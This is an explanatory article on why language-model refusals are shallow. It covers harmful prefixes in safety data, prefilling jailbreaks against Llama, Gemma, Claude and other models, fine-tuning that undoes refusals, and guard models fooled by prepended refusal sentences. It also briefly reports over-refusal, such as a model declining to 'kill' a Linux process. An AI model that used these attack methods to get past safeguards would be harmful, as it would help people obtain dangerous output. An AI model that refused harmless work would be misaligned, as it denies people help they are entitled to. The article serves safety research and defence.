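# Harmful prefixes in safety training data and shallow refusals in language models

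## How language models are trained to refuse

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write instructions that would help someone do serious harm, so their developers train them to refuse certain requests. Much of this training uses examples that pair a harmful request with a reply declining it. The resulting refusals hold up fairly well against plainly worded requests, but much less well against people who deliberately try to get around them. A weakness that has drawn particular attention since 2024 is that a model will often complete a reply that has already begun to comply, even when it would have refused if it had chosen the opening words itself. Many researchers suspect this happens because the training examples hardly ever show a reply that starts harmfully and then turns to refusal.

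### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described below, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps. For a reply $y$ to a request $x$ the product is

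$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the reply tokens before it.

In this basic procedure the model never deletes a token. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for all later ones, just as the request is. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one small factor makes it small. Suppose a model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and the rest of the answer, once that token is in place, a probability of 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model looks safe in ordinary use. But if someone inserts the first token by hand, the model writes the rest nine times out of ten. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case, in which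 the first token has a probability of 0 and everything after it has a probability of 1.

### From base model to aligned model

Pre-training on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, produces a base model, which mostly just continues text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may add more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy, instead of answering. Further training turns it into an aligned model, which follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Meta's Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat are one such pair, and Google's Gemma-7B and Gemma-7B-IT are another. These models are old now, but they recur in this literature because researchers can obtain both members of each pair and compare them token by token.

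An aligned model receives a conversation as one sequence, with special tokens marking where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. The model then continues from the token that opens the reply.

The first step in alignment is usually supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers take a request together with the reply they would like to see, and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that this reply becomes more probable. The quantity that they drive down, the loss, is

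$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $D$ is the set of training examples and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The sum runs over the reply only. As Lambert explains, developers mask out the tokens of the request, so that the model learns to produce replies and does not learn to predict what users will ask. A typical safety training example looks like this:

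| Part | Text | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | [harmful request] | No |
| Opening of the reply | I cannot help with that. | Yes |
| Rest of the reply | [reason for refusing, perhaps a harmless alternative] | Yes |

If the model at first gives the opening token "I" a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the loss (the negative natural logarithm of 0.05). Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the token adds about 0.1. Each term of the sum is the loss on one token of the refusal, given the request and the refusal tokens before it. Because the example doesn't contain the opening of a harmful answer, no term depends on the probability of a refusal after such an opening.

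Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using scores for whole replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set out the sequence that became standard. After supervised fine-tuning, people compare replies to the same request and mark which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices and gives each reply a score. In the usual formula, a reply that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If people mark refusals of harmful requests as better than compliance, refusals score higher and the model produces more of them.

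A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a language model that chases its scores too hard can end up writing nonsense. Trainers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token $v$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

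Suppose that only two tokens can come next, "Sorry" and "Sure", and that an aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while its base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence of the aligned model from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Swapping the two models gives 1.36, so the order matters. If further into the reply the aligned model gives two tokens 0.55 and 0.45, and the base model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is only about 0.005. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. Qi and colleagues use this measure for a different purpose than RLHF trainers do. They compute it at each successive position of a harmful answer to find where in a reply the training has changed the predictions. A large value means that the predictions differ, but, as they caution, not necessarily in the safe direction.

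Direct preference optimisation (DPO), described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), learns from the same kind of comparisons but without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. For each pair of replies, training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the model. In a safety pair, the preferred reply is a refusal and the rejected reply is a harmful answer. The data therefore includes harmful replies, but only as text to make less likely, never followed by a refusal. Because the log-probability of the rejected reply is a sum over its tokens, training can satisfy the objective by sharply lowering the probability of the first token and changing the later ones little. Lambert mentions that DPO often lowers the probability of both replies, the rejected one by more. Some researchers think the lost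 probability goes to text that appears in neither reply.

Leading developers have since moved on from plain refusal training. OpenAI taught its o1 and o3 models to reason about a written safety policy before replying, and with GPT-5 it also changed the reward. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so that a severe violation gets zero and a bare refusal gets little. Yuan and colleagues criticize the older training for teaching models to judge the apparent intent of a request. When they asked o3 for the same details about igniting pyrotechnics in two different wordings, it answered one in full and refused the other. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training research towards safe replies that include explanations and alternatives. The dispute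 over harmful prefixes, though, began with models that had plain refusal training.

### Attacks, measures and test sets

A jailbreak is a technique that gets an aligned model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request, for instance as a cipher, a piece of code or a hypothetical scenario. Others append a string of characters found by a computer search.

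Prefilling is a more direct method, in which someone fixes the first tokens of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can do this, because they control the whole sequence, including the tokens after the marker that opens the reply. Some commercial services have offered it too. Qi and colleagues (2024) noted in their preprint that Anthropic's interface for Claude then supported prefilling, for the innocent purpose of "better steerability". Depth is the number of reply tokens already in place when a researcher tests whether the model can still refuse.

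The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack. If a model gives harmful answers to 33 of 330 requests, the rate is 10%. Papers differ in how they judge harmfulness. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the replies, whereas *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), a paper by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tencent, used human graders. That paper also used 200 requests for most attacks but only 50 for two resource-intensive ones. A difference of a few percentage points between two papers may therefore mean very little.

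A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. Models can also err by refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. Lambert recalls an early chat model that, when asked how to "kill" a Linux process (stop a running program), declined to help "harm or destroy Linux processes or any other living being". He warns against blaming such cases on training alone, because the standing instructions a company gives its deployed model also contribute.

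Four test sets come up repeatedly:

- HEx-PHI contains 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. Qi and colleagues added a harmful answer to each, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, so that they could prefill the first tokens of those answers.
- AdvBench is the set of harmful instructions used in the 2023 paper on GCG, an attack that searches automatically for a string to append to a request.
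- HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences; *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* drew half of its 200 test questions from it.
- XSTest measures over-refusal, with harmless requests that sound dangerous and really harmful ones for contrast.

### Harmful prefixes in training and at use

In safety training data, a harmful prefix is the opening of a harmful answer, placed at the start of a reply and followed by a refusal. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* takes the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, with *k* chosen at random, and places them before a safe reply. The loss excludes the harmful tokens, so the model is trained to write only what comes after them. Qi and colleagues call examples of this kind safety recovery examples. In these, the harmful answer may break off mid-sentence and be followed by "I cannot fulfill your request." They concede that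 the result is not coherent language.

When a model is in use, someone may prefill its reply with a harmful prefix to get it to write the rest. Unlike in training, no refusal is supplied, so whether the model refuses depends on what it learned. A model can also write a harmful opening itself, either by chance when sampling the first tokens or because a user worded the request to elicit one. It is then in much the same situation as if the opening had been prefilled.

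### The argument from missing examples

Qi and colleagues and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* arrived at about the same time at an explanation of why refusals fail after a harmful opening. Put as an argument with separate premises, it runs:

1. Safety training data almost never show a refusal after a harmful beginning.
2. Models trained on such data decide whether to refuse in the first tokens of the reply.
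3. The gap in the data causes the early decision.
4. Jailbreaks that change the opening of a reply therefore succeed.

The conclusion that both papers draw is that adding the missing examples should help.

Safety training data rarely contains replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, a pattern that *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* calls refusal position bias. Qi and colleagues observe that people who write model replies have no natural reason to write one like this. RLHF does not fill the gap, because it scores replies that the model itself has written. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for what would have followed. Qi and colleagues use the term "shallow alignment" to mean that the model decides at the start of its reply whether to refuse.

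It is harder to establish that refusals are shallow because the training data lacks examples of refusals that follow harmful prefixes. The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, so changing the first token is an easy way to make a harmful answer improbable, and training might produce this change even with richer data. It is also not obvious that all jailbreaks work by changing the opening of a reply, and Qi and colleagues say that their account does not cover every vulnerability. Wei and colleagues had earlier attributed such failures to competing objectives, such as being helpful and being safe, and to safety training that generalises less widely than a model's other abilities. Both explanations could be true, or the earlier one could account for many of the same failures without the missing examples.

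The practical conclusion can hold even if the causal claim is wrong. Recovery examples might fix a fault that had some other cause, so their success is only weak evidence that the gap in the data caused the fault.

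## What safety training data contain and what they leave out

The argument from missing examples starts from the claim that safety training data almost never show a model refusing after it has begun a harmful reply. Two patterns account for this, and papers on the subject often conflate them. The first is that harmful text is far more common in users' requests than in the model's replies. The second is refusal position bias, the tendency for refusals to come at the start of a reply. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* describes words such as "Sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologize" as consistently falling within the first few tokens of a safe reply.

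In 2024, Liu and colleagues made an early argument that models are less well guarded against harmful text in their own replies than in what users write. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* focuses more on where in a reply the model refuses, for two reasons. A model that has to decide at the first token has only the request to go on, and some requests don't show what the answer will contain. The model may also learn to refuse only at the start of a reply, which would leave it with no learned way of stopping later.

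### The empty cell

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 contain harmful requests and 9,000 contain ordinary ones. Of the harmful requests, 980 are paired with refusals and 20 with harmful answers that a reviewer missed. The table counts how the replies continue, given the text already in the model's context. All the numbers are invented.

| Text so far (invented counts) | The reply refuses next | The reply continues with an answer |
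|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, reply not yet begun | 980 | 20 |
| Harmful request, harmful opening of the reply | **0** | 20 |
| Ordinary request, agreeable opening of the reply | 0 | 9,000 |

The 20 overlooked examples appear in both of the upper rows, once before the reply starts and once partway through it. The argument is about the zero in bold, a gap that a recovery example would fill. The number below it should be zero, because a model should not refuse halfway through a harmless reply, such as a cake recipe.

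The skew between requests and replies is that 1,000 examples have harmful text in the request but only 20 have it in the reply. Refusal position bias is that all 980 refusals come at the start of the reply. A developer could reduce either one and still leave the bold cell empty. For an experiment on over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) rewrote safety examples so that the refusal came in the middle or at the end, after sentences explaining what was wrong with the request. No harmful text precedes the refusal in those replies. Adding more harmful answers would reduce the skew, but it would make the model worse, and every refusal would still come at the start.

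In the ordinary examples in the bottom row, an opening such as "Sure, here is" comes before an answer thousands of times and never before a refusal, so the model learns to follow it with an answer. Ordinary examples usually outnumber safety examples in research mixtures. Kim and Kim combined 1,024 general examples with 256 safety examples, and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* used 60,000 general examples and 3,000 harmful instructions. When someone prefills the response to a harmful request with an agreeable opening, the request resembles those in the 980 refusal examples, but the opening resembles those in the 9,000 answers. No example in the training data shows whether the model should refuse or answer in this case.

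The model might still behave well in the case an empty cell represents, because it might generalise from the 980 refusals and learn to refuse harmful requests at any point in a reply. If it doesn't, no term in the training loss corrects it.

### How training methods leave it empty

Qi and colleagues point out that human writers don't naturally start an answer and then refuse. This point applies to less supervised fine-tuning data than it used to, because models now write many of the refusals. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* took its safe replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes training on toxic prompts paired with refusals generated by GPT-4o. But an aligned model almost always puts its refusal first, so a dataset made from its replies will have the same bias as one written by people, and possibly a stronger one.

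Cleaning the data can also remove the harmful text needed to build recovery examples, which combine a harmful opening with a refusal. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a safety set of about 5,000 harmful instructions derived from an earlier collection that included detailed harmful replies. The researchers dropped those replies and paired each instruction only with a refusal, to concentrate on safety. The choice is understandable because a developer who leaves harmful text in the replies must also keep it out of the loss, or the model will learn to write it.

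Some newer safety sets include reasoning. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), safety training after pre-training typically relies on curated safe data or on written reasoning about safety. The paper that describes the 5,000 instructions also describes a set built with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in which the safe reply comes with a record of the model working out why the request is harmful and how to decline it. If the reasoning counts as part of the reply, the refusal may come hundreds of tokens in. But the text before it discusses the danger, so the model still gets no practice at abandoning a harmful answer that it has started.

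Reinforcement learning could supply examples of recovery from harmful openings only if the model produced such openings often enough, and a rough calculation suggests that it rarely does. Suppose a model that has already learned to refuse opens harmfully in 1 of every 1,000 replies to harmful requests, and returns to a refusal after 1 in 20 of those openings. Out of 20,000 sampled replies, about 20 will begin harmfully and one of those will recover. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that appears in the samples, so it has only one recovery to reinforce. The other 19 replies receive low scores, and training can reduce their number simply by making harmful openings rarer.

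Developers can make harmful openings more likely to appear in training by using requests designed to provoke them. The reward model still has to score replies that start badly and end well, and its scores for them are uncertain if it was trained only on comparisons between clean refusals and full answers.

### Harmful replies in preference data

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) notes that the rejected reply in a DPO safety pair can be harmful. A dataset made up of pairs like this has a harmful reply for every harmful request, which largely removes the imbalance between the two. The claim that safety data contain no harmful replies is therefore wrong for preference training methods such as DPO.

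The preference pairs used in DPO still have refusal position bias, because the harmful reply and the refusal are separate texts that both start from the bare request. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected reply, so it somewhat discourages the thirtieth harmful token given the 29 before it. But no example shows the model what to write there instead, so the probability taken from that token may go to a refusal or to another wording of the same harmful answer.

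Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, identify a further weakness by working out the gradient of the DPO loss, the quantity that determines how training changes the weights. For a request $x$ with a safe reply $y^s$ and a harmful reply $y^h$, the size of the update depends on the factor

$$w = \frac{r(y^h \mid x)^{\beta}}{r(y^s \mid x)^{\beta} + r(y^h \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

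where $r$ is the reply's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start both ratios equal 1 and $w$ is 0.5. As the harmful reply becomes less likely relative to the safe one, $w$ shrinks and learning from that pair slows down. Zhao and colleagues conclude that DPO puts too much of its effort into suppressing harmful replies and too little into making refusals more likely.

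The formula also shows how a model could have harmful replies in its training data and still learn mostly about their openings. Let $\beta$ be 0.1, and suppose that training has made each of the first five tokens of the harmful reply 10,000 times less likely while leaving the refusal's probability unchanged. This makes the whole harmful reply $10^{20}$ times less likely and lowers $w$ from 0.5 to about 0.01. Because $w$ multiplies the update for every token in the reply, the updates for later tokens also shrink to about a fiftieth of their earlier scale, even though those tokens' probabilities have not changed. The example is invented, and real training will spread the change less neatly.

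Zhao and colleagues also criticise existing methods for treating each reply as wholly safe or wholly unsafe, with no category for replies that change from one to the other partway through. They were proposing a replacement for DPO, so they had reason to stress its faults. Harmful replies in preference pairs can still be useful. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports that DPO, which it tested as a comparison, made most of the attacks less successful.

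Real preference data can be much messier than these descriptions. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset is a public collection of human preferences that people have used to train more than 200 models. For its "harmless" part, crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies out of a model and then marked the more harmful of two candidates. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read about 4,200 of the 42,000 conversations that the crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful, and sorted them into three groups:

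| Preferred conversation | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refuses for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: harmless only because the model fails, for instance by writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful: preferred because the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

In more than two fifths of these conversations, the preferred reply was itself harmful. If training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies, as it did in Chehbouni and colleagues' experiments, the model directly learns to imitate them. The finding is good evidence that harmful text isn't confined to the requests. But it gives little reason to think the data contain replies that start harmfully and then recover by refusing. A harmful reply that runs to its end is another example of continuing, and proper refusals are a small minority. The audit didn't record where in a reply the refusals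 appeared, so occasional recoveries may exist.

### Counts of where refusals stand

Few people have measured refusal position bias in safety training data, although much depends on it. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* supports its claim about training examples by illustrating a typical one, and it counts refusals only in models' replies.

Kim and Kim counted refusals in Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, a public chat dataset that pairs unsafe requests with safe replies. They searched the replies for a list of common refusal phrases and found that 1,922 of 2,163 (89%) opened with a refusal and then explained it. In a random sample of 256 replies, drawn the same way as their training data, 222 (87%) did so.

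That is strong evidence of the bias in this dataset, though the remaining 241 replies are less clear. Some may be bare refusals, or refusals worded in ways the list didn't include. Others may give safe advice without refusing, and some may refuse late. Late refusals therefore make up at most 11% of the replies, but the count doesn't show how many there are or what came before them, which is what matters for the empty cell. One dataset of about 2,000 examples is also a narrow basis for a claim about safety training in general.

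### The refusal-cue shortcut in guard models

Larger counts exist for a different kind of system. A guard model is a classifier that reads a request and a reply and judges whether they are harmful, so that a company can block bad output from its chat model. Some of the datasets for training guards label each reply twice, once for whether it refuses and once for whether it is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, used the two labels to audit a pair of widely used sets. These are their counts for replies to harmful requests:

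| Reply | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |

In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals are labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, all but 114 refusals (0.58%) are labeled this way. So hardly any reply in these sets combines a refusal with harmful content. Feng and colleagues attribute this to how developers often build such sets, collecting harmless replies from aligned models, which tend to refuse, and harmful replies from unaligned ones.

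A guard trained on these data could do well by classifying any reply that contains a refusal as harmless. To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a refusal to the beginning of harmful replies from a test set. They used three refusal sentences, including "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request." For WildGuard-7B, the guard trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of the three changed the verdict from harmful to unharmful in 37.72% of the harmful replies. With three control sentences, such as a remark that Paris is the capital of France, the figure was only 0.71%. The guard had detected only 67% of the harmful replies before any sentence was added, so the refusals reversed more than half of its correct detections.

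The two guards trained on GR-Train showed the same weakness less strongly. The smaller changed its verdict in 21.71% of cases and the larger in 15.96%, compared with about 5% for the controls. A third dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies that do more than refuse, for instance by explaining a harm or offering other help. Two guards trained on Aegis2 or on data derived from it changed their verdicts in 5.57% and 4.93% of cases, close to their control rates. This ordering fits the idea that the data produced the shortcut. But the guards also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not run the cleaner test of retraining one guard on two versions of the same data.

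Guards are classifiers and do not write replies, so their failure differs from the one that prefilling exposes in chat models. The shortcut is also less tied to position, since a refusal inserted in the middle of a reply still misled WildGuard-7B in 18.86% of cases, and one at the end did so in 19.57%. The empty row in WildGuardMix does not exactly match the missing recovery examples either, because it would also include replies that refuse and then answer anyway. Still, the audit shows that a combination missing from safety data can leave a trained model with a bad rule, and that ordinary data collection produces such gaps unintentionally.

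### Unpublished training data

The public datasets above are small compared with those large developers use, which are mostly private. Kim and Kim tested the officially released chat versions of four model families, including Llama and Gemma, but couldn't properly compare them with their own models because the companies had not disclosed the alignment data or the training procedure. The released models behaved very differently from one another, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, so it isn't safe to assume that all developers train on similar examples.

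For commercial models, the first premise rests partly on inference. Researchers know how the usual methods work and what some public datasets contain, and they can see that many models refuse at the start of a reply or not at all. But anyone who infers from this behaviour that examples are missing can't then use the same behaviour as proof that their absence caused it. The inference is also weaker for recent models than for those of 2023 and early 2024, because the case for recovery examples has been public since mid-2024 and a developer could have added thousands of them without telling anyone.

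## The evidence that refusals are decided in the first tokens

The second and fourth premises of the argument from missing examples are that models decide whether to refuse in the first tokens of a reply, and that jailbreaks which change those tokens therefore succeed. Researchers have tested both premises, mostly on open models, because most tests need control over the reply or access to the model's probabilities.

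### Shallow alignment defined

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow if it changes the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens of the reply, just enough to produce a basic refusal. To see how this can be enough, take a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ and split off its first token, $h_1$:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\cdot \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Here $h_{>1}$ stands for everything after the first token. Training can make the product small by shrinking either factor, as these invented numbers show:

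| Model | First token | Rest of the reply, given the first token | Whole harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Aligned at the first token only | 0.0006 | 0.5 | 0.0003 |
| Aligned after the first token only | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |

Ordinary safety tests, which measure the rate of complete harmful replies to plain requests, give the same result for both aligned models, 3 in 10,000. But if someone prefills the first token, the model in the second row completes the harmful reply half the time, compared with once in 2,000 attempts for the model in the third row.

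Alignment counts as deep only if the probability $\pi(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k})$ stays low as the number of harmful tokens already in place, $k$, increases, at least up to some large number. The definition doesn't specify how many tokens count as "the first few", but several of the experiments use five.

### Stock refusals

Aligned models use very few phrases to open their refusals. On the HEx-PHI requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

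To measure the effect of these phrases alone, Qi and colleagues made the corresponding base models begin each reply with one. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

| Opening fixed in advance | Llama-2-7B base, harmful replies | Gemma-7B base, harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
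| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Pre-training has evidently already taught these models that compliance rarely follows an opening refusal. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only the opening phrase of the model's response.

That makes the shortcut available, but it doesn't prove that training takes it. One result even suggests that training also changed some of what comes after the words "I cannot", at least in replies that start with a refusal. If it hadn't, the chat version of Llama-2 should have behaved like the base model once those words were in place and given harmful replies 16.4% of the time, but it gave none.

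### Differences between aligned and base models by position

A more direct test is to compare the aligned model with its base model at each position in a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this for Llama and Gemma and found that the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Thirty tokens in, for example, the aligned model's predictions are much closer to those of a model with no safety training.

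This closely fits the definition of shallow alignment, but there are two reasons not to rest the premise on it alone. The first is that the pattern isn't specific to safety. As Qi and colleagues acknowledge, Lin and colleagues had already found that aligned and base models differ less as a text goes on, in work that wasn't about harmful requests. Part of the decline may occur because a longer text constrains its own continuation more, whichever model is used.

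The other reason is that a small divergence at each position can add up to a large effect over many positions. Suppose that at every token of a harmful answer, an aligned model has a 2% chance of switching to a refusal, while its base model has a 0.01% chance. If the models otherwise agree, the divergence at each position is only about 0.09, yet the aligned model would abandon 87% of harmful answers within 100 tokens. Researchers can rule this out only by letting the model continue and checking whether it refuses.

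### Refusals after a harmful opening

Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's reply to each HEx-PHI request with the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model write the rest. They left out its system prompt, the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation, because attacks usually succeed more often without it.

| Harmful tokens already in place | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
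|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0% | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 47.9% |

Most of the rise comes from the first five tokens. Lengthening the prefix from 5 to 40 tokens adds only another 15 percentage points, and after that the rate drops a little, perhaps because a long prefix leaves less of the answer to write. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if the model decided whether to refuse in its first tokens.

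In more than two fifths of cases, the model still didn't give a fully harmful answer, even with 40 harmful tokens in place. Some of those replies may be late refusals, and others may be vague or incomplete answers that GPT-4 graded below 5. The attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* examines 800 replies from each of two Llama-3 chat models under six kinds of attack, and records whether words of refusal appeared within the first five tokens or later.

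| Model | Refusal within the first five tokens | Refusal later | No refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct | 478 | 2 | 320 |
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 441 | 2 | 357 |

Of the 322 replies in which the smaller model did not refuse at once, it refused later in two, or 0.6%. The larger model's rate was about the same. Some of the other 320 replies may have been harmless, leaving the model nothing to refuse, so the true rate of recovery may be somewhat higher. But it would have to be many times higher for these models to refuse reliably partway through a reply.

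These tests used models from 2023 and 2024 and fairly short prefixes. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended them to prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens and to nine open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families. OpenAI released the gpt-oss family in 2025. Well-aligned models rarely write such long harmful answers, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to produce them. They took requests from four public test sets, prefilled part of the harmful answer, and searched the next 50 tokens for phrases such as "I cannot".

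On AdvBench, a 25-token prefix reduced refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%. With a 500-token prefix, Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of the time, depending on the test set. This rules out a small but steady chance of refusing at every token, at least for this model. A 2% chance per token, for example, would have produced a refusal within 50 tokens in about 64% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 separately, through Anthropic's API. It refused more often than the open models at first, but after 100 harmful tokens it refused less than 25% of the time on AdvBench. With more harmful tokens, its refusal rate fell towards a range of 0% to 15% across the four test sets.

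The keyword search counts only explicit refusals, so a model that stopped writing, steered towards something harmless or refused after 60 tokens would count as having failed. A refusal rate near zero therefore doesn't mean an attack success rate near 100%. That may be why these results look so much worse than the 57% that Qi and colleagues found. The researchers were also proposing a defence, which reinserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, so low refusal rates without it helped their case. But the choice of measure can't easily explain the same collapse across so many models.

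Work from 2026 suggests that developers of open models have not fixed the problem. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks using 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable opening succeeded 49.6% of the time on average across five models without the paper's defence. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* and found all of them vulnerable to some degree, although certain large reasoning models resisted generic openings better than the rest. Their success rates were often above 95%, but they counted a request as answered if any of several attempts worked, so these rates aren't comparable with those from a single attempt.

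How much this matters depends on who controls the start of the reply. Anyone running an open model controls it and can also switch off any filters supplied with the model. If a model runs only on a company's servers, the company decides whether to accept prefilled replies and can also screen requests and outputs. Anthropic's interface still accepted prefilled replies for Claude Sonnet 4 when Zhang and colleagues ran their tests in 2025. A company can block this attack by no longer accepting them, but the model's refusals may still be as shallow as before.

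### What later training changes first

Fine-tuning an aligned model on a small number of harmful examples can quickly undo its refusals. If those refusals depend on the first few tokens of the response, fine-tuning should mainly change how the model predicts those tokens.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per weight update. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of plainly worded test requests. That rose to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they compared positions in the reply, they found that the loss was highest on the first few tokens, because the aligned model gave harmful openings a very low probability. Those tokens therefore produced the largest updates, and the model's predictions changed most there.

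Harmless training data can have a milder version of this effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on dialogue summaries, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates, and hundreds more updates changed it little. They suggest that the openings are again the cause. Llama-2-7B-Chat has learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the summaries start without preamble. Training therefore makes large changes to the predictions for the first tokens, and these may disturb the refusals too. This hypothesis fits the timing, but they didn't test it separately.

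If the first tokens matter this much, protecting them during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals. To test this, Qi and colleagues replaced the usual loss with one that resists change by different amounts at different positions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

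Here $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is a frozen copy of the model before fine-tuning, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $\beta_t$ sets the resistance at position $t$. The formula is easier to understand from its gradient. It is the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that each token's contribution has a weight

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the frozen copy. At the start of training $r_t$ is 1, so the weight is 1 and the token is learned in the ordinary way. As training makes the token more likely, the weight falls, and it falls much faster when $\beta_t$ is large. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to the fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones, which gives these weights:

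| Token's probability compared with the frozen copy | First token | Second to fifth tokens | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 times higher | 0.06 | 0.000002 | 0.67 |

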